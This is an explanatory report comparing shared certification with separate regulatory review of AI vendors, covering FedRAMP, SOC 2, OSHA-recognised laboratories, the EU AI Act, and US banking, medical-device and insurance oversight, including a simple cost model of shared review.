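# Shared certification bodies and separate regulatory review of AI vendors

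## What it means to review an AI vendor once or many times

An AI vendor sells other organisations the use of an AI model or of software built on one. Buyers and the authorities that supervise them usually want evidence that the product is safe before the buyers depend on it. Under separate review, each buyer or authority evaluates the vendor itself. Under shared review, one body (the evaluator) examines the vendor, and several buyers or authorities (the relying parties) act on its finding. Cloud computing and electrical equipment have had forms of shared review for years, but for AI the choice between separate and shared review is still open. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) covers state and federal legislation, executive actions and industry plans for outside assessment in the United States.

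Suppose a vendor sells one language model to four customers. A bank uses it to answer account holders' questions, a hospital to summarise patients' notes, and a US federal agency to sort letters from the public. A European employer uses it to rank job applicants through a recruiting tool that the vendor also sells.

The bank's risk managers will want to know how often the model gives people wrong answers about their money, and the bank's supervisors will ask whether the bank understands what it has bought. The hospital worries about a summary that leaves out an allergy, and a medical-device regulator may take an interest if the software strays into diagnosis. At the agency, a senior official has to decide whether government data would be safe in the vendor's cloud service. The employer wants to know that the tool ranks applicants lawfully, and the national market surveillance authority, which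 polices products on sale in an EU country, may want to see the vendor's paperwork. Insurers and investors can ask too. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts both among the outsiders who need a reliable way to check that promised safeguards exist.

Some of these questions overlap. All four customers send data to the same company, so one good check of its security might serve them all. Other questions hardly overlap, so even careful tests of the hospital's summaries won't show the employer whether the tool ranks women below men with the same record.

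### Testing, audit, attestation, certification, accreditation, authorization

Testing is the narrowest of these. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020) defines it as determining one or more characteristics of an object according to a procedure. A vendor that asks its model ten thousand questions about drug doses and counts the errors has tested the model. The test produces an error rate but does not determine whether that rate is good enough.

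An audit compares what the auditor finds with requirements set beforehand, and it can cover records and working practices as well as products. For example, an auditor might find that a vendor's engineers release updates without the sign-off that the vendor's policy requires. This is a complete audit, even though it does not result in a certificate.

ISO/IEC use "attestation" for any statement that someone has shown the requirements to be met. Accountants use it more narrowly, for a signed opinion on claims that a company's management has made. The narrow sense is more useful because it distinguishes an opinion from a pass. The best-known example is SOC 2, a report on how a service company protects its customers' data. According to the Journal of Accountancy, it includes management's assertion about the company's controls and the opinion of a certified public accountant (CPA) on that assertion.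 Linford & Co's *What Is SOC 2 Compliance?* explains that no governing body grants a SOC 2 badge, although people often call companies "SOC 2 certified".

Certification is a third party's formal statement that a product, service or process meets a stated standard. ISO/IEC defines a third party as independent of the supplier, with no interest in using what it assesses. A supplier's statement about itself is called a declaration.

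Accreditation is a formal finding that a laboratory or audit firm is competent and impartial enough to do a particular kind of evaluation. Authorization is a decision about risk. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary page *Security Authorization* defines it as a senior official's decision to let a system operate and to explicitly accept the risk of doing so.

The vendor can have almost any of these without the others. If it obtains a certification from FedRAMP, the US government's programme for checking the security of cloud services, the agency still should not use the model until the agency's official authorizes it. Conversely, federal policy, in a memorandum that FedRAMP reproduces, provides for temporary authorizations of up to twelve months so that agencies can pilot a service before it has full FedRAMP status. An accredited evaluator may never have looked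 at an AI model. The ISO/IEC definition of certification doesn't require the certifier to be accredited, so the vendor could buy a certificate from a firm whose competence nobody has checked.

Vendors of recruiting tools assess their own compliance with the EU's AI Act, which may surprise a European employer because the Act classes these tools as "high-risk". The European Commission's *Article 43*, the official text of the relevant rule, requires these vendors to follow a procedure based on internal control. The vendor verifies its own quality management system and examines its own technical documentation, as Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* sets out. It then issues a declaration. Amendments postponed the high-risk rules, and they took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*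 (2026). The new date for recruiting tools is 2 December 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page by the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

Official usage also changes. Older federal standards, which NIST still quotes, used "accreditation" for the decision that agencies now call authorization. In 2026, FedRAMP began calling its own authorizations "certifications" to avoid confusion with an agency's authorization to operate, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026). The new word is an improvement, though it may not be quite right by the ISO/IEC vocabulary either. FedRAMP works on behalf of the agencies that will use the service, and ISO/IEC classes central government purchasing offices as second parties. It has no specific term for second-party attestations.

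### Five decisions inside "shared certification"

A proposal for shared certification of AI combines five separate decisions: who writes the standard, who evaluates, who pays, who checks the evaluator, and who decides what to do with the result. Authorities can share any one of these decisions and keep the other four.

The vendor's four customers could agree on one written test of data security and each run it separately. They could instead hire one laboratory to test against four different standards. They could also split the cost of a review, and each could still reach its own verdict. Federal agencies have an arrangement close to this last one. The policy that FedRAMP reproduces lets agencies with similar needs pool resources for a joint authorization.

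Sharing only the check on evaluators is an old practice in the United States. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal regulator of workplace safety, requires an independent laboratory to approve most electrical equipment used at work. OSHA does not test the equipment or write the product standards itself. According to its *Certification of Workplace Products by Nationally Recognized Testing Laboratories* (2010), it recognises private laboratories and regularly evaluates them, and the laboratories test products against standards written by US standards organisations. UL, the best-known name among these laboratories, is used by separate organisations. According to ANSI's *UL Enterprise Rebrands its Three Organizations* (2022), UL Standards & Engagement is a nonprofit that develops standards, and UL Solutions is a commercial business.

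Sharing the final decision is the biggest step, because each customer gives up the power to reject a vendor. FedRAMP leaves that decision with each agency. By law, agencies must presume that a FedRAMP security assessment is adequate for their use, but an official at each agency must still sign an authorization and accept the risk.

The table compares four existing schemes on these five decisions. Notified bodies, in the last row, are organisations that an EU member state designates to assess products before they carry the CE mark, the sign that a product meets EU requirements. AICPA is the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants.

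| Scheme | Who writes the standard | Who evaluates | Who pays | Who checks the evaluator | Who decides on the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedRAMP | FedRAMP's Board, in line with NIST standards | An independent assessor, then FedRAMP | The vendor hires the assessor | FedRAMP | Each agency |
| SOC 2 | AICPA | A CPA firm | The vendor | State accountancy boards; peer reviewers | Each customer that reads the report |
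| UL and rival laboratories | US standards organisations | Any laboratory that OSHA recognises for that type of product | The manufacturer | OSHA | The laboratory; employers rely on its mark |
| EU notified bodies | EU legislators, with European standards bodies | The notified body that the vendor picks | The vendor | The member state that designated it | The notified body, for the whole EU market |

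In every row of the table, the company under evaluation hires its evaluator. This is called the client-pays model, and it creates an obvious conflict of interest. The last column varies a great deal. Readers of a SOC 2 report have to judge it for themselves, and in the Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of 'fast and easy' threaten SOC credibility* one auditor points out that a business partner may reject a poor one. An employer who sees a laboratory's mark on a power tool has no report to assess. Proposals for "a FedRAMP for AI" and "a UL for AI" therefore differ most in how much judgement they leave to the relying party.

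### The organisation, the model and the use

The five decisions leave open what the evaluator examines. ISO/IEC call this the object of conformity assessment, and their examples include products, processes, data, claims and whole organisations. For an AI vendor, three objects matter most.

A review can examine the vendor's organisation, including who can reach the model's files, who approves a release and what staff do after an incident. Much existing certification is of this kind. The International Accreditation Forum, which closed at the start of 2026, noted in *What is certification?* (2021) that people most often associate the word with management-system standards such as ISO 9001, which concern how an organisation runs itself. A review can also examine the model, measuring its error rates or how readily it helps with a cyberattack, with no particular customer in mind. Or it can examine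 the model in a particular use, such as the hospital's summaries, with the hospital's own records, instructions, settings and tired night staff.

A certificate for one of these does not cover the others. A vendor with excellent security procedures can sell a model that drops allergies from summaries. A model that does well on general medical questions may do badly on one hospital's abbreviations. Even a careful trial on the hospital's own wards won't show whether the vendor's employees can read its patients' notes.

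FedRAMP certifies a "cloud service offering", which the June 2026 terms of FedRAMP (2026) define as a specific, packaged cloud product or service. This does not fit any of the three exactly. The certification concerns the security of the service through which the agency reaches the model, and is not evidence that the model's answers are accurate.

Brundage and his co-authors want auditors of the most advanced AI companies to start from the organisation, because they think risk arises from models, hardware and management together, and an evaluator who examines only one component can reach the wrong conclusion about the whole. They say these audits also need a second layer that examines how systems behave in particular high-risk settings. They also hold that an audit of a company building on someone else's model is fully credible only if an auditor has examined that model too. If they are right,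 shared review of the vendor could relieve the hospital of part of its work, mostly the part it is worst placed to do, but the hospital would still need to run the trial on its own wards.

Reviews of how an AI system is used are also the hardest to share. The Center for Democracy and Technology notes that assessors struggle to predict how people will use or misuse a system in different settings, and that evaluations often fail to measure what their designers intended.

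### When the model changes a week later

Suppose the vendor passes every check in March. A week later it replaces the model with a retrained version that is faster but omits allergies more often, and nobody has noticed the omissions yet. What can a customer still conclude from the certificate?

The certificate formally remains in force until it expires or the body that issued it suspends or withdraws it. ISO/IEC defines it as a statement, based on a decision, that someone has demonstrated conformity, and that statement is still true of what happened in March. ISO/IEC calls the repeated checks that keep a certificate valid "surveillance", and a certifier whose next check is in the autumn will learn of the new model then.

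When a vendor replaces a model with an updated version, what a customer can infer from an earlier certificate depends on what was certified. A certificate for the vendor's organisation keeps most of its value, and may even offer some reassurance if it covers how the vendor approves updates. A certificate for the model now describes a product the vendor no longer sells. A hospital's own trial of the old model has lost its value in the same way, and the hospital may not know it.

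Existing schemes treat changes made after approval very differently. Under OSHA's strict rule, a change to a product's features or design after approval voids the approval, even if the change was inadvertent. The laboratory also inspects the factory periodically to check that its products are identical to the one it tested. This works for a motor, but a vendor that retrains its model every few weeks would spend most of the year without a valid certificate, or would stop improving the model to keep one.

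FedRAMP has moved the other way. Its earlier rules, kept for reference in FedRAMP's *Significant Changes*, classed adding a model to an approved AI service as an "adaptive" change, which needed the agency's review and approval beforehand. In February 2026, FedRAMP's *Delivering Significant Change* (2026) announced that vendors would no longer need permission to improve their own services. Under the current rules, FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026), adding a model is still an adaptive change if it does not expose federal data to new services, but the vendor only has to give notice within ten business days after finishing it. A new AI capability that affects federal data in a different way, for instance by training on it, is "transformative", and the vendor must give notice at least 30 business days before starting. These rules already apply to new certifications under 20x,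 the newer type, and will apply to existing certifications from 1 January 2027.

The vendor sorts its own changes into these categories and keeps records that FedRAMP can ask to see. The published examples include adding a model but not retraining an existing one, so our vendor would have to decide for itself which category retraining belongs in. The lighter rule is defensible for a security certificate, since retraining a model on the same servers may not change how well data is protected, but it would be a poor rule for a certificate about the model's behaviour, which retraining does change.

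The AI Act takes a middle course, requiring a new assessment after a "substantial modification". According to The Art of Service's summary, the Act exempts changes that the vendor determined in advance for a system that continues to learn. If the recruiting tool were substantially modified, the vendor would assess itself a second time.

Brundage and colleagues expect this problem to be routine and warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that each finding state the conditions under which it is valid and lapse automatically when one of them fails. Meanwhile, auditors would review major events such as a new release, and software would monitor what changes fastest. A certificate like this would have named the March version of the model and lapsed the day the vendor replaced it.

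Someone would still have to notify the customers. FedRAMP's rules require the vendor to notify FedRAMP and every agency that uses the service, but not the bank or the hospital unless the vendor has agreed to include them.

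## Separate review by each regulator

No US authority reviews AI products across all sectors, so neither the bank nor the hospital can assume that a regulator will tell it about the new model. Each sector's regulator uses powers that predate language models, and most of these powers apply to the vendor's customer rather than the vendor. For example, bank supervisors oversee banks, and state insurance departments oversee insurers. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, is the main exception because it deals directly with the product's maker.

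### Banks

Federal bank supervisors approach AI vendors mainly through two sets of guidance, one on suppliers of any kind and one on models. The supplier guidance, from 2023, suggests that a bank look into a supplier's finances, information security, past incidents and subcontractors before signing a contract, and keep checking afterwards.

Four federal agencies proposed a shorter replacement for the 2023 guidance in September 2026. They are the Federal Reserve, the credit unions' regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits. According to Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026), the new text drops the long lists of factors. A bank could also decide that a supplier's other strengths make up for its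 refusal to allow site visits or share certain information. The bank would stay liable for what the supplier does when carrying out regulated banking activities. Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) reports that comments are open until 16 December. The 2023 guidance stands until the agencies finish the new one.

The Federal Reserve, OCC and FDIC jointly issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* in April 2026. Under the guidance, a bank that buys a model should validate it or hire an outsider to do so. The bank should learn how the vendor designed the model and what data went into it, then compare the model's outputs with actual outcomes. The agencies acknowledge that a vendor may withhold code, data and methods that the bank would have if it had built the model itself.

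This would suit a credit-scoring model but does not cover the language model that answers account holders' questions. The agencies left generative and agentic AI out of the guidance because these systems are new and changing fast. The agencies plan to request information on how banks use such systems, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). Meanwhile, Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, expects banks' other risk-management practices to cover them, as Law360's *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword To Banks* reports.

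Under the guidance, the vendor has no direct obligations to the bank's supervisors. The bank asks the vendor for evidence, using whatever leverage its contract provides, and then answers to its examiners. Neither set of guidance is enforceable, although supervisors can act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

The Bank Service Company Act, a 1962 federal law, gives supervisors one direct way to review vendors, by letting them examine a company's work for a bank as if the bank were doing it itself. The federal agencies use this power to examine the largest technology suppliers jointly, and client banks can get a copy of the main report, so one examination serves several agencies and many banks. The Act's wording is broad enough to cover much of what an AI vendor does for a bank, but the agencies choose whom to examine and concentrate on suppliers that serve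 many banks. In September 2026, regulators also proposed closer oversight of the firms that run banks' core systems, because these firms sometimes tell their customers very little (Campbell, 2026, *Regulators propose new guidance on core providers*).

### Medical devices

The manufacturer of software for diagnosing or treating disease usually has to apply to the FDA before selling it, unless the risk is low enough for an exemption. For a moderate-risk product, the manufacturer typically shows that the software is "substantially equivalent" to a device already lawfully on the market. A novel product of low or moderate risk goes through a separate route called De Novo, and the riskiest products need premarket approval.

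In each case, the company states what the software does and which patients it is meant for. It then submits software documentation, cybersecurity information and test results that support that use. The FDA's reviewers mostly judge the company's evidence and seldom run their own tests. The hospital does not have to show the FDA how the software performs on its wards.

If a start-up builds a diagnostic tool on a vendor's language model, the start-up must give the FDA the evidence, even though the vendor holds much of it. The FDA partly solves this problem with master files, which let a supplier send confidential information directly to the agency. Several device makers can refer to the same file with the supplier's permission. The vendor therefore writes the common evidence only once, but the FDA does not approve the file itself and considers its contents again each time an application relies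 on them.

The hospital's note summariser might be exempt from all of this. In 2016 Congress removed some software from the FDA's remit, including certain tools that support clinicians' decisions and let them check the basis of a recommendation themselves. If the summariser falls outside that remit, only the hospital reviews how well it works.

### Insurance

US states regulate insurance separately and coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which drafts common rules but cannot impose them. The NAIC's current proposal, *Regulatory Framework for Third-Party Data and Model Vendors* (2026), covers data and models that insurers buy to price and underwrite property and casualty policies, such as home and car insurance.

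Under the July draft, vendors would register voluntarily in a single registry run by the NAIC. The December 2025 version required them to register with state insurance departments, according to Foley & Lardner's *NAIC Fall Meeting Update*. Vendors that register would describe their ownership and how they govern their data and models, list the insurers that have bought from them, and promise to answer regulators' questions by set deadlines. On request, they would hand over model documentation, validation results, any bias tests and change logs.

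Each year a senior leader at the vendor would sign a statement that its governance works and its models comply with the law in every state where insurers use them. The NAIC calls this an attestation, but it is the vendor's own declaration, since no outside auditor is involved. The sanction is stronger than the entry requirement, because a regulator could bar insurers in its state from using a model whose vendor withheld information.

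Insurers would keep all their existing duties, including filing their rates in each state, testing the model on their own business and answering for unfair discrimination. The NAIC's working group discussed the draft on 12 August but did not adopt it at that meeting, according to the NAIC's *Meeting Summary Report* (2026). The registry would be an attractive target for hackers. *NAIC Says Data Taken in Hack Has Been Published Online* (Hemenway, 2026) reports that hackers stole data from the NAIC's systems in June and published it online.

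### The common part and the use-specific part

All three regimes mix two kinds of evidence. Common evidence concerns the vendor and its model, whoever the customer is. It covers security, data handling, and general behaviour such as how often the model invents facts. Use-specific evidence concerns one task, with one group of people and one set of consequences.

| | Banks | Medical devices | Property and casualty insurance (NAIC draft) |
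|---|---|---|---|
| Who owes the evidence | The bank, which gets what it can from the vendor | The device maker | The insurer; a registered vendor would also answer regulators |
| Common part | The vendor's security, finances and incident record; how it built the model | Software documentation and cybersecurity | The vendor's governance, the origin of its data, model documentation |
| Use-specific part | Accuracy for this bank's customers and products | Performance for the stated purpose and patients | Sound and lawful rates for this insurer's customers in this state |

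The FDIC wants banks to share the common part of supplier reviews. Clark Hill's *The FDIC Looks to Establish Standards-Setting Body for Bank-Third Party Partnerships* (2026) describes a July 2026 draft plan for a voluntary body whose independent assessors would check a supplier once against published standards and list it in a registry open to banks. Jaeger's *New standard-setting body created to streamline how financial institutions assess third-party technology* (2026) reports that the Third-Party Assessments and Standards Council, a voluntary body with a similar aim, launched in November.

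Supporters and critics of the FDIC's plan largely agree on what certification can cover. Banks would reuse certificates only for the standardised parts of their checks, according to PYMNTS's *Reusable FinTech Certification Could Streamline Bank Due Diligence* (2026). *The FDIC's fintech certifications end where partnership risks begin* (Mittal, 2026) calls the plan valuable within its limits, but argues that it cannot account for risks that arise only when a particular bank works with a particular supplier.

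### What sharing the common part would save

If *n* authorities separately review the same vendor, the total cost is *n*(*F* + *s*), where *F* is the cost of reviewing the common part once and *s* is the cost of each authority's use-specific review. Under shared review, one evaluator reviews the common part and every authority relies on that review, so the total is *F* + *ns*. The saving is (*n* − 1)*F*, which does not depend on *s* because each authority pays for its use-specific review either way.

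The savings from shared review depend on how much of the cost is common to all the authorities. As an illustration, if there are six authorities, a common cost of $600,000 and a specific cost of $100,000 per authority, separate review costs $4.2 million in total and shared review costs $1.2 million. If the two costs are swapped, separate review still costs $4.2 million, but shared review costs $3.7 million.

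Sharing therefore saves 71% of the total in the first case and 12% in the second. Adding more authorities raises the proportion saved, but never above the common part's share of a single full review, which is six-sevenths in the first case and one-seventh in the second. The formula leaves out the cost of running the shared scheme. In the second case, a scheme that cost more than $500,000 to run would cost more than it saved.

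In one Utah pilot, nearly all of the review is specific to the use. On 5 October 2026 the state began letting an AI system from Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026). The system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterward up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample.

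A certificate for Nolla's data security would be useful to Utah, but it would not show whether the system mistakes rosacea for acne or asks about pregnancy before prescribing a retinoid cream. Physicians have to check what the system prescribes to real patients, and that supervision would account for most of the cost of a review.

However, this evidence is specific to the use, not to Utah, so another state that wanted the same product for similar patients could answer many of its questions from the record of the first 500. In the formula, part of *s* would move into *F*. Sharing is therefore likely to save more among regulators of the same activity in different places than among regulators of different activities in one country. A bank supervisor and the FDA share little beyond an interest in the vendor's security, while state insurance departments reviewing the same pricing model ask many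 of the same questions under different laws. For this reason, the NAIC's registry makes more sense than a registry for all AI customers would.

### How much outside review vendors face

The formula also assumes that all *n* authorities currently pay for an outside review of the common part. If only *m* of them do, sharing saves (*m* − 1)*F*. In the first example, if only two of the six authorities commissioned such a review, the saving would fall from $3 million to $600,000. If none did, shared review would add $600,000 in costs for a check that no authority had before.

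*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, August 2026) covers jurisdictions including the EU, the UK, Japan, Brazil and Kenya, none of which hosts a developer of the most advanced models. It identifies 136 provisions on evaluating or verifying general-purpose AI. Ninety provide for self-assessment and 30 allow assessment by an independent third party. Some provisions count in both groups because they offer a choice.

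Only six of the 136 provisions are in binding law, and only two of those six require anything of the company that built the model. Of the 136, 43 place the duty on deployers, the organisations that use AI, and 40 place it on providers.

These figures weaken the claim that vendors face much duplicated outside review. In most of these provisions, the organisation with the duty checks its own compliance, and almost none of the provisions are binding. A vendor selling in all twenty places would probably repeat a lot of paperwork, such as similar self-assessments in different formats, but outsiders would seldom examine it twice for the same thing. A shared evaluator would therefore save little in these places, and the better argument for one is that it would add outside scrutiny where there is now very little.

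The survey counts provisions rather than actual reviews. It leaves out the US and China, and it covers only rules on general-purpose AI, which excludes many ordinary rules on banks and medical devices that also apply to AI. The independent checks it found are concentrated in financial supervision and data protection. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates, for instance, calls for a yearly cybersecurity review of outside AI providers by qualified external parties. If several banks each commissioned that review of the same vendor, they would duplicate work. In the US, the repetition that PYMNTS describes likewise comes from banks running similar checks on the same suppliers. The evidence therefore supports the claim of duplicated review much better for customers' security checks than for reviews by regulators.

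### The case for keeping reviews separate

Regulators review AI vendors separately partly because the law gives them separate jobs. The FDA has to decide whether a device is safe and effective for its purpose, and an insurance department has to decide whether rates discriminate unfairly. Neither can hand its decision to the other or to a private certifier. But a regulator can make its own decision without gathering every fact itself. Agencies that jointly examine bank suppliers, for example, can use the shared evidence to reach separate decisions.

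Confidentiality is a harder legal problem. Under the NAIC's draft, the registry would share a vendor's confidential documents only with states that have the authority to keep them secret, and some states might have to change their laws before they could receive them.

The second argument for separate review is that each regulator knows its own field. Bank examiners understand lending, and FDA reviewers understand clinical evidence. The Federal Reserve and its fellow agencies point out that similar models at two banks may present different risks. The argument is strong for the use-specific part of a review but weak for the common part, because knowing about mortgages doesn't help anyone test whether outsiders can trick a language model into revealing data.

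State bank regulators have already begun to pool what they know. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that they supervise about 79% of US banks and that in September 2026 their umbrella group published a set of questions, document requests and risk tiers for examining AI. Each examiner still has to ask the questions, though. A shared evaluator wouldn't automatically have more expertise, and Clark Hill doubts whether the FDIC's proposed body would have enough to certify the newest technology.

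Accountability is the third argument for separate review, and it holds even if repeated review catches no more errors. Examiners know whom to blame for a failure when a bank has done its own review, but if a thousand banks have relied on one certificate, each can blame the certifier. The proposals for banks and insurers address this by leaving responsibility with the customer. Morrison Foerster explains that banks could draw on consortia, standard-setting bodies and outside auditors but would remain liable.

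This is a good reply as long as the customer can see enough to judge the model. A small bank that is liable for a model whose design the vendor won't disclose has little ability to do so. An evaluator with real access to the vendor could give the bank a better basis for its decision than another questionnaire would.

Separate supervision does not guarantee consistent accountability either. The Consumer Bankers Association (2025), a lobby group for retail banks, complained that federal agencies interpret and apply the same guidance inconsistently. Its members would benefit from lighter supervision, but the complaint is plausible because the guidance consists of broad principles that leave a lot to each examiner's judgment.

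Liability could also shift in practice while the rules stay the same. Clark Hill asks whether pressure from regulators or the industry would make the FDIC's voluntary certificate a de facto requirement. If it did, a bank that chose an uncertified vendor after careful review might find it harder to justify its choice than a bank that chose a certified vendor without further review.

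## Reusing one government authorization: FedRAMP

Federal agencies have shared security reviews of cloud services since 2011, when the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets management rules for agencies, created FedRAMP. Before that, each agency vetted services itself, and agencies sometimes interpreted the same federal requirements differently, according to the nonprofit news organisation ProPublica. The General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency, runs the programme on the principle of "do once, use many times". Congress wrote the programme into law in December 2022 with the FedRAMP Authorization Act.

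OMB requires agencies to use FedRAMP for cloud services, so an AI vendor that wants federal customers normally has to go through it. People who propose "a FedRAMP for AI" assume that the scheme works, which can be checked against its record.

### From the vendor's assessor to the agency's signature

The traditional process, Rev5, takes its name from the fifth revision of NIST's catalogue of security controls. It starts when a vendor finds a sponsor, meaning a federal agency that wants the service and is willing to authorize it first. GAO's *Cloud Security* (2024), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, sets out the steps:

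1. The vendor writes a security plan that describes the requirements its service must meet and the controls it uses to meet them.
2. The vendor hires a third-party assessment organization, a private firm that FedRAMP recognises. The firm plans its tests with the agency's input, runs them and reports the results.
3. The vendor writes a plan for fixing the weaknesses that the assessor found.
4. The agency reviews these documents, known together as the package, and raises any problems with the vendor and the assessor. If it finds the remaining risk acceptable, it signs an authorization to operate.
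5. FedRAMP's staff review the assessor's plan and report. Once the vendor has dealt with any remaining issues, FedRAMP gives the service its own approval.

A separate path, through a joint board of three agencies, has since closed.

FedRAMP's staff mostly read documents and leave the testing to the assessor, so a careless assessor can undermine every later step. Two of the 13 vendors GAO selected for its audit complained that assessors interpreted the requirements inconsistently. FedRAMP released new mandatory training for assessors in August 2023.

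Assessors also depend on the vendor's honesty. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced the indictment of a former Accenture employee accused of hiding a cloud platform's deficiencies from assessors. She has pleaded not guilty. Prosecutors have not charged Accenture, which says it reported the matter to the government itself.

### What a second agency can take on trust

A second agency that wants the same service doesn't have to commission another assessment. It reads the existing package, judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable for its own data and purposes, and signs its own authorization. It must also secure its own side of the service. The usual tasks include controlling access, logging events, managing information and training users, according to a letter from FedRAMP's director, Pete Waterman, to the programme's board (FedRAMP, 2025).

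The 2022 Act requires agencies to presume that a FedRAMP assessment is adequate (the "presumption of adequacy"). According to Federal News Network's *CIO council building list of 'top-tier' services amid FedRAMP reforms*, an agency can still add security requirements if it thinks the package falls short of its needs.

A tax agency and a parks agency can therefore use the same test results and reach different decisions, because a leak of tax records would do more harm than a leak of campsite bookings. The Act is meant to stop agencies from paying more than once for the common part (*F* in the earlier formula).

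Agencies have been slow to act on it. In September 2025, nearly three years after the Act passed, the federal chief information officer, Greg Barbaccia, was still working on a process for applying the presumption. He described the obstacle as partly cultural and urged agencies to trust one another. In his letter that December, Waterman wrote that most agencies had not updated their security policies as the law required. He blamed this on FedRAMP's failure to give them a clear starting point.

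### Cost, time and reuse

Reuse has still grown a lot. According to GAO, the 24 largest agencies held 390 FedRAMP authorizations in June 2017, 926 in July 2019 and 1,478 in April 2023. These totals include first authorizations by sponsors as well as reuse. FedRAMP had approved 300 services by April 2023, so each had about five agency authorizations on average. Six agencies held 100 or more authorizations each, while 13 held fewer than 50. Nine agencies also reported using cloud services that FedRAMP had not approved.

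The savings are harder to establish. Five agencies estimated for GAO what they spent sponsoring 59 services from 2020 to 2022, and nearly all the estimates fell between $69,000 and $400,000. Eight vendors reported a total of $12.4 million, with individual figures from $300,000 to $3.7 million. The vendors included different costs in their figures. One vendor's $367,000 covered only its assessor, while another's $3 million also covered labour, contractors and infrastructure changes. GAO concluded that OMB could not tell from such data whether it was meeting its goal of reducing costs.

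Any rough estimate of the savings from reuse depends heavily on the missing data. The Department of Veterans Affairs estimated that it spent about $380,000 on each service it sponsored. If four later agencies each avoided that much work, reuse would save about $1.5 million per service. But the Small Business Administration estimated its own cost at only $18,000 per service, which would reduce the saving to $72,000. Later agencies would also spend something on reading the package, which would lower either figure.

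Sponsorship creates a free-rider problem because the first agency does most of the work and the others benefit. Officials at five of the six agencies that GAO questioned said they lacked the money, staff or time to sponsor a service. Four vendors said they had struggled to find a sponsor. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, said in 2024 that several agencies sponsored none of the cloud services they used.

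The process was also slow. FedRAMP (2025) wrote that the programme was "in crisis" in October 2024. The final review alone took more than a year, and sometimes nearly two. A new vendor that found a sponsor could expect the whole process to take two or three years. FedRAMP had approved little more than 350 services in 13 years, and nearly 90 more were waiting.

Over the next twelve months FedRAMP cleared the Rev5 backlog, completed 131 Rev5 authorizations and cut its final review to under 30 days. That time excludes the vendor's preparation, the assessor's tests and the sponsoring agency's review. Agencies issued 350 new authorizations by reusing existing packages.

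FedRAMP managed this with fewer people. Waterman said in September 2025 that its $22 million budget had fallen by half that January and that its headcount had fallen from 80 to 28. FedRAMP put nearly all its staff on the backlog, but it also narrowed the final review. Reviewers would now check that agencies had the information they needed to judge the risk, and would stop trying to eliminate all risk themselves, so some of the speed probably came from checking less. People who have worked for FedRAMP told ProPublica that it had become little more than a rubber stamp, while GSA said that reforms had strengthened its oversight.

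Outsiders now have less information to settle that argument. According to FedRAMP's change log (2026), the programme stopped showing reuse metrics publicly on its Marketplace, the online list of approved services, on 17 July 2026. Some listings still give a count. For example, EconoTimes' *FedRAMP Lists Perplexity's Platform as Class C Certified* (2026) found three authorizations on the page for Perplexity, an AI search company. But without the totals, it is difficult to check how often agencies reuse FedRAMP's work.

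### The 20x redesign

In March 2025, GSA announced FedRAMP 20x, a replacement for Rev5. Instead of describing its controls in long documents, as Rev5 requires, a vendor reports on Key Security Indicators, which are measurable outcomes, and uses software to produce as much of the evidence as possible in machine-readable form. For example, instead of writing a paragraph about how its administrators log in, a vendor might supply data showing that every administrator account requires a second proof of identity. A reviewer can check such data quickly, and the vendor can refresh it every day.

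Coalfire's *FedRAMP 20x Class B and Class C Pipelines Are Open* (2026) points out that vendors no longer need an agency sponsor under 20x. This removes the free-rider problem, but it also removes the Rev5 step in which a sponsoring agency, with its own data at stake, reviewed the package before FedRAMP did. FedRAMP's small staff therefore have only the assessor's work to build on.

The vendor still needs an outside assessor. 360 Advanced (2026), a compliance firm, announced that it had assessed the first service to receive a mid-level certification under the full 20x rules. EconoTimes reports that from January 2027, a yearly independent assessment must cover every Key Security Indicator.

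In June, FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) introduced the Consolidated Rules for 2026, a single set of rules for both 20x and Rev5. Existing Rev5 services must adopt them by 1 January 2027, and FedRAMP will stop taking new Rev5 applications on 11 June 2027. The rules replace the old impact levels with lettered classes, which FedRAMP (2026) explained in July. Will (2026), in *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification*, counted the certifications at the start of November.

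| Class | What it replaces | 20x applications | 20x certifications by 3 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | "FedRAMP Ready", the old entry-level listing | Open since 3 August 2026 | Seven |
| B | Low impact | Open since 31 August 2026 | Twelve from the pilot, including Google's Gemini for Government |
| C | Moderate impact | Open since 31 August 2026 | Perplexity under the full rules; OpenAI's ChatGPT and about a dozen others from the pilot |
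| D | High impact | Pilot planned for late 2026 | None |

A vendor can apply for Class A with a SOC 2 Type II report, which covers how well the vendor's controls worked over a period of time. The vendor can therefore use an audit it bought for its commercial customers to support an entry-level federal certification. Once a Class A service has a federal customer, the vendor has twelve months to begin moving to Class B or higher.

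### The priority track for conversational AI

In August 2025 the council of federal chief information officers asked FedRAMP to review AI chatbots first, and GSA announced a priority track that month. The track was open to services that federal workers would use routinely, that agencies already wanted, and that were on GSA's main purchasing schedule. Vendors also had to be able to meet the 20x pilot's requirements within two months.

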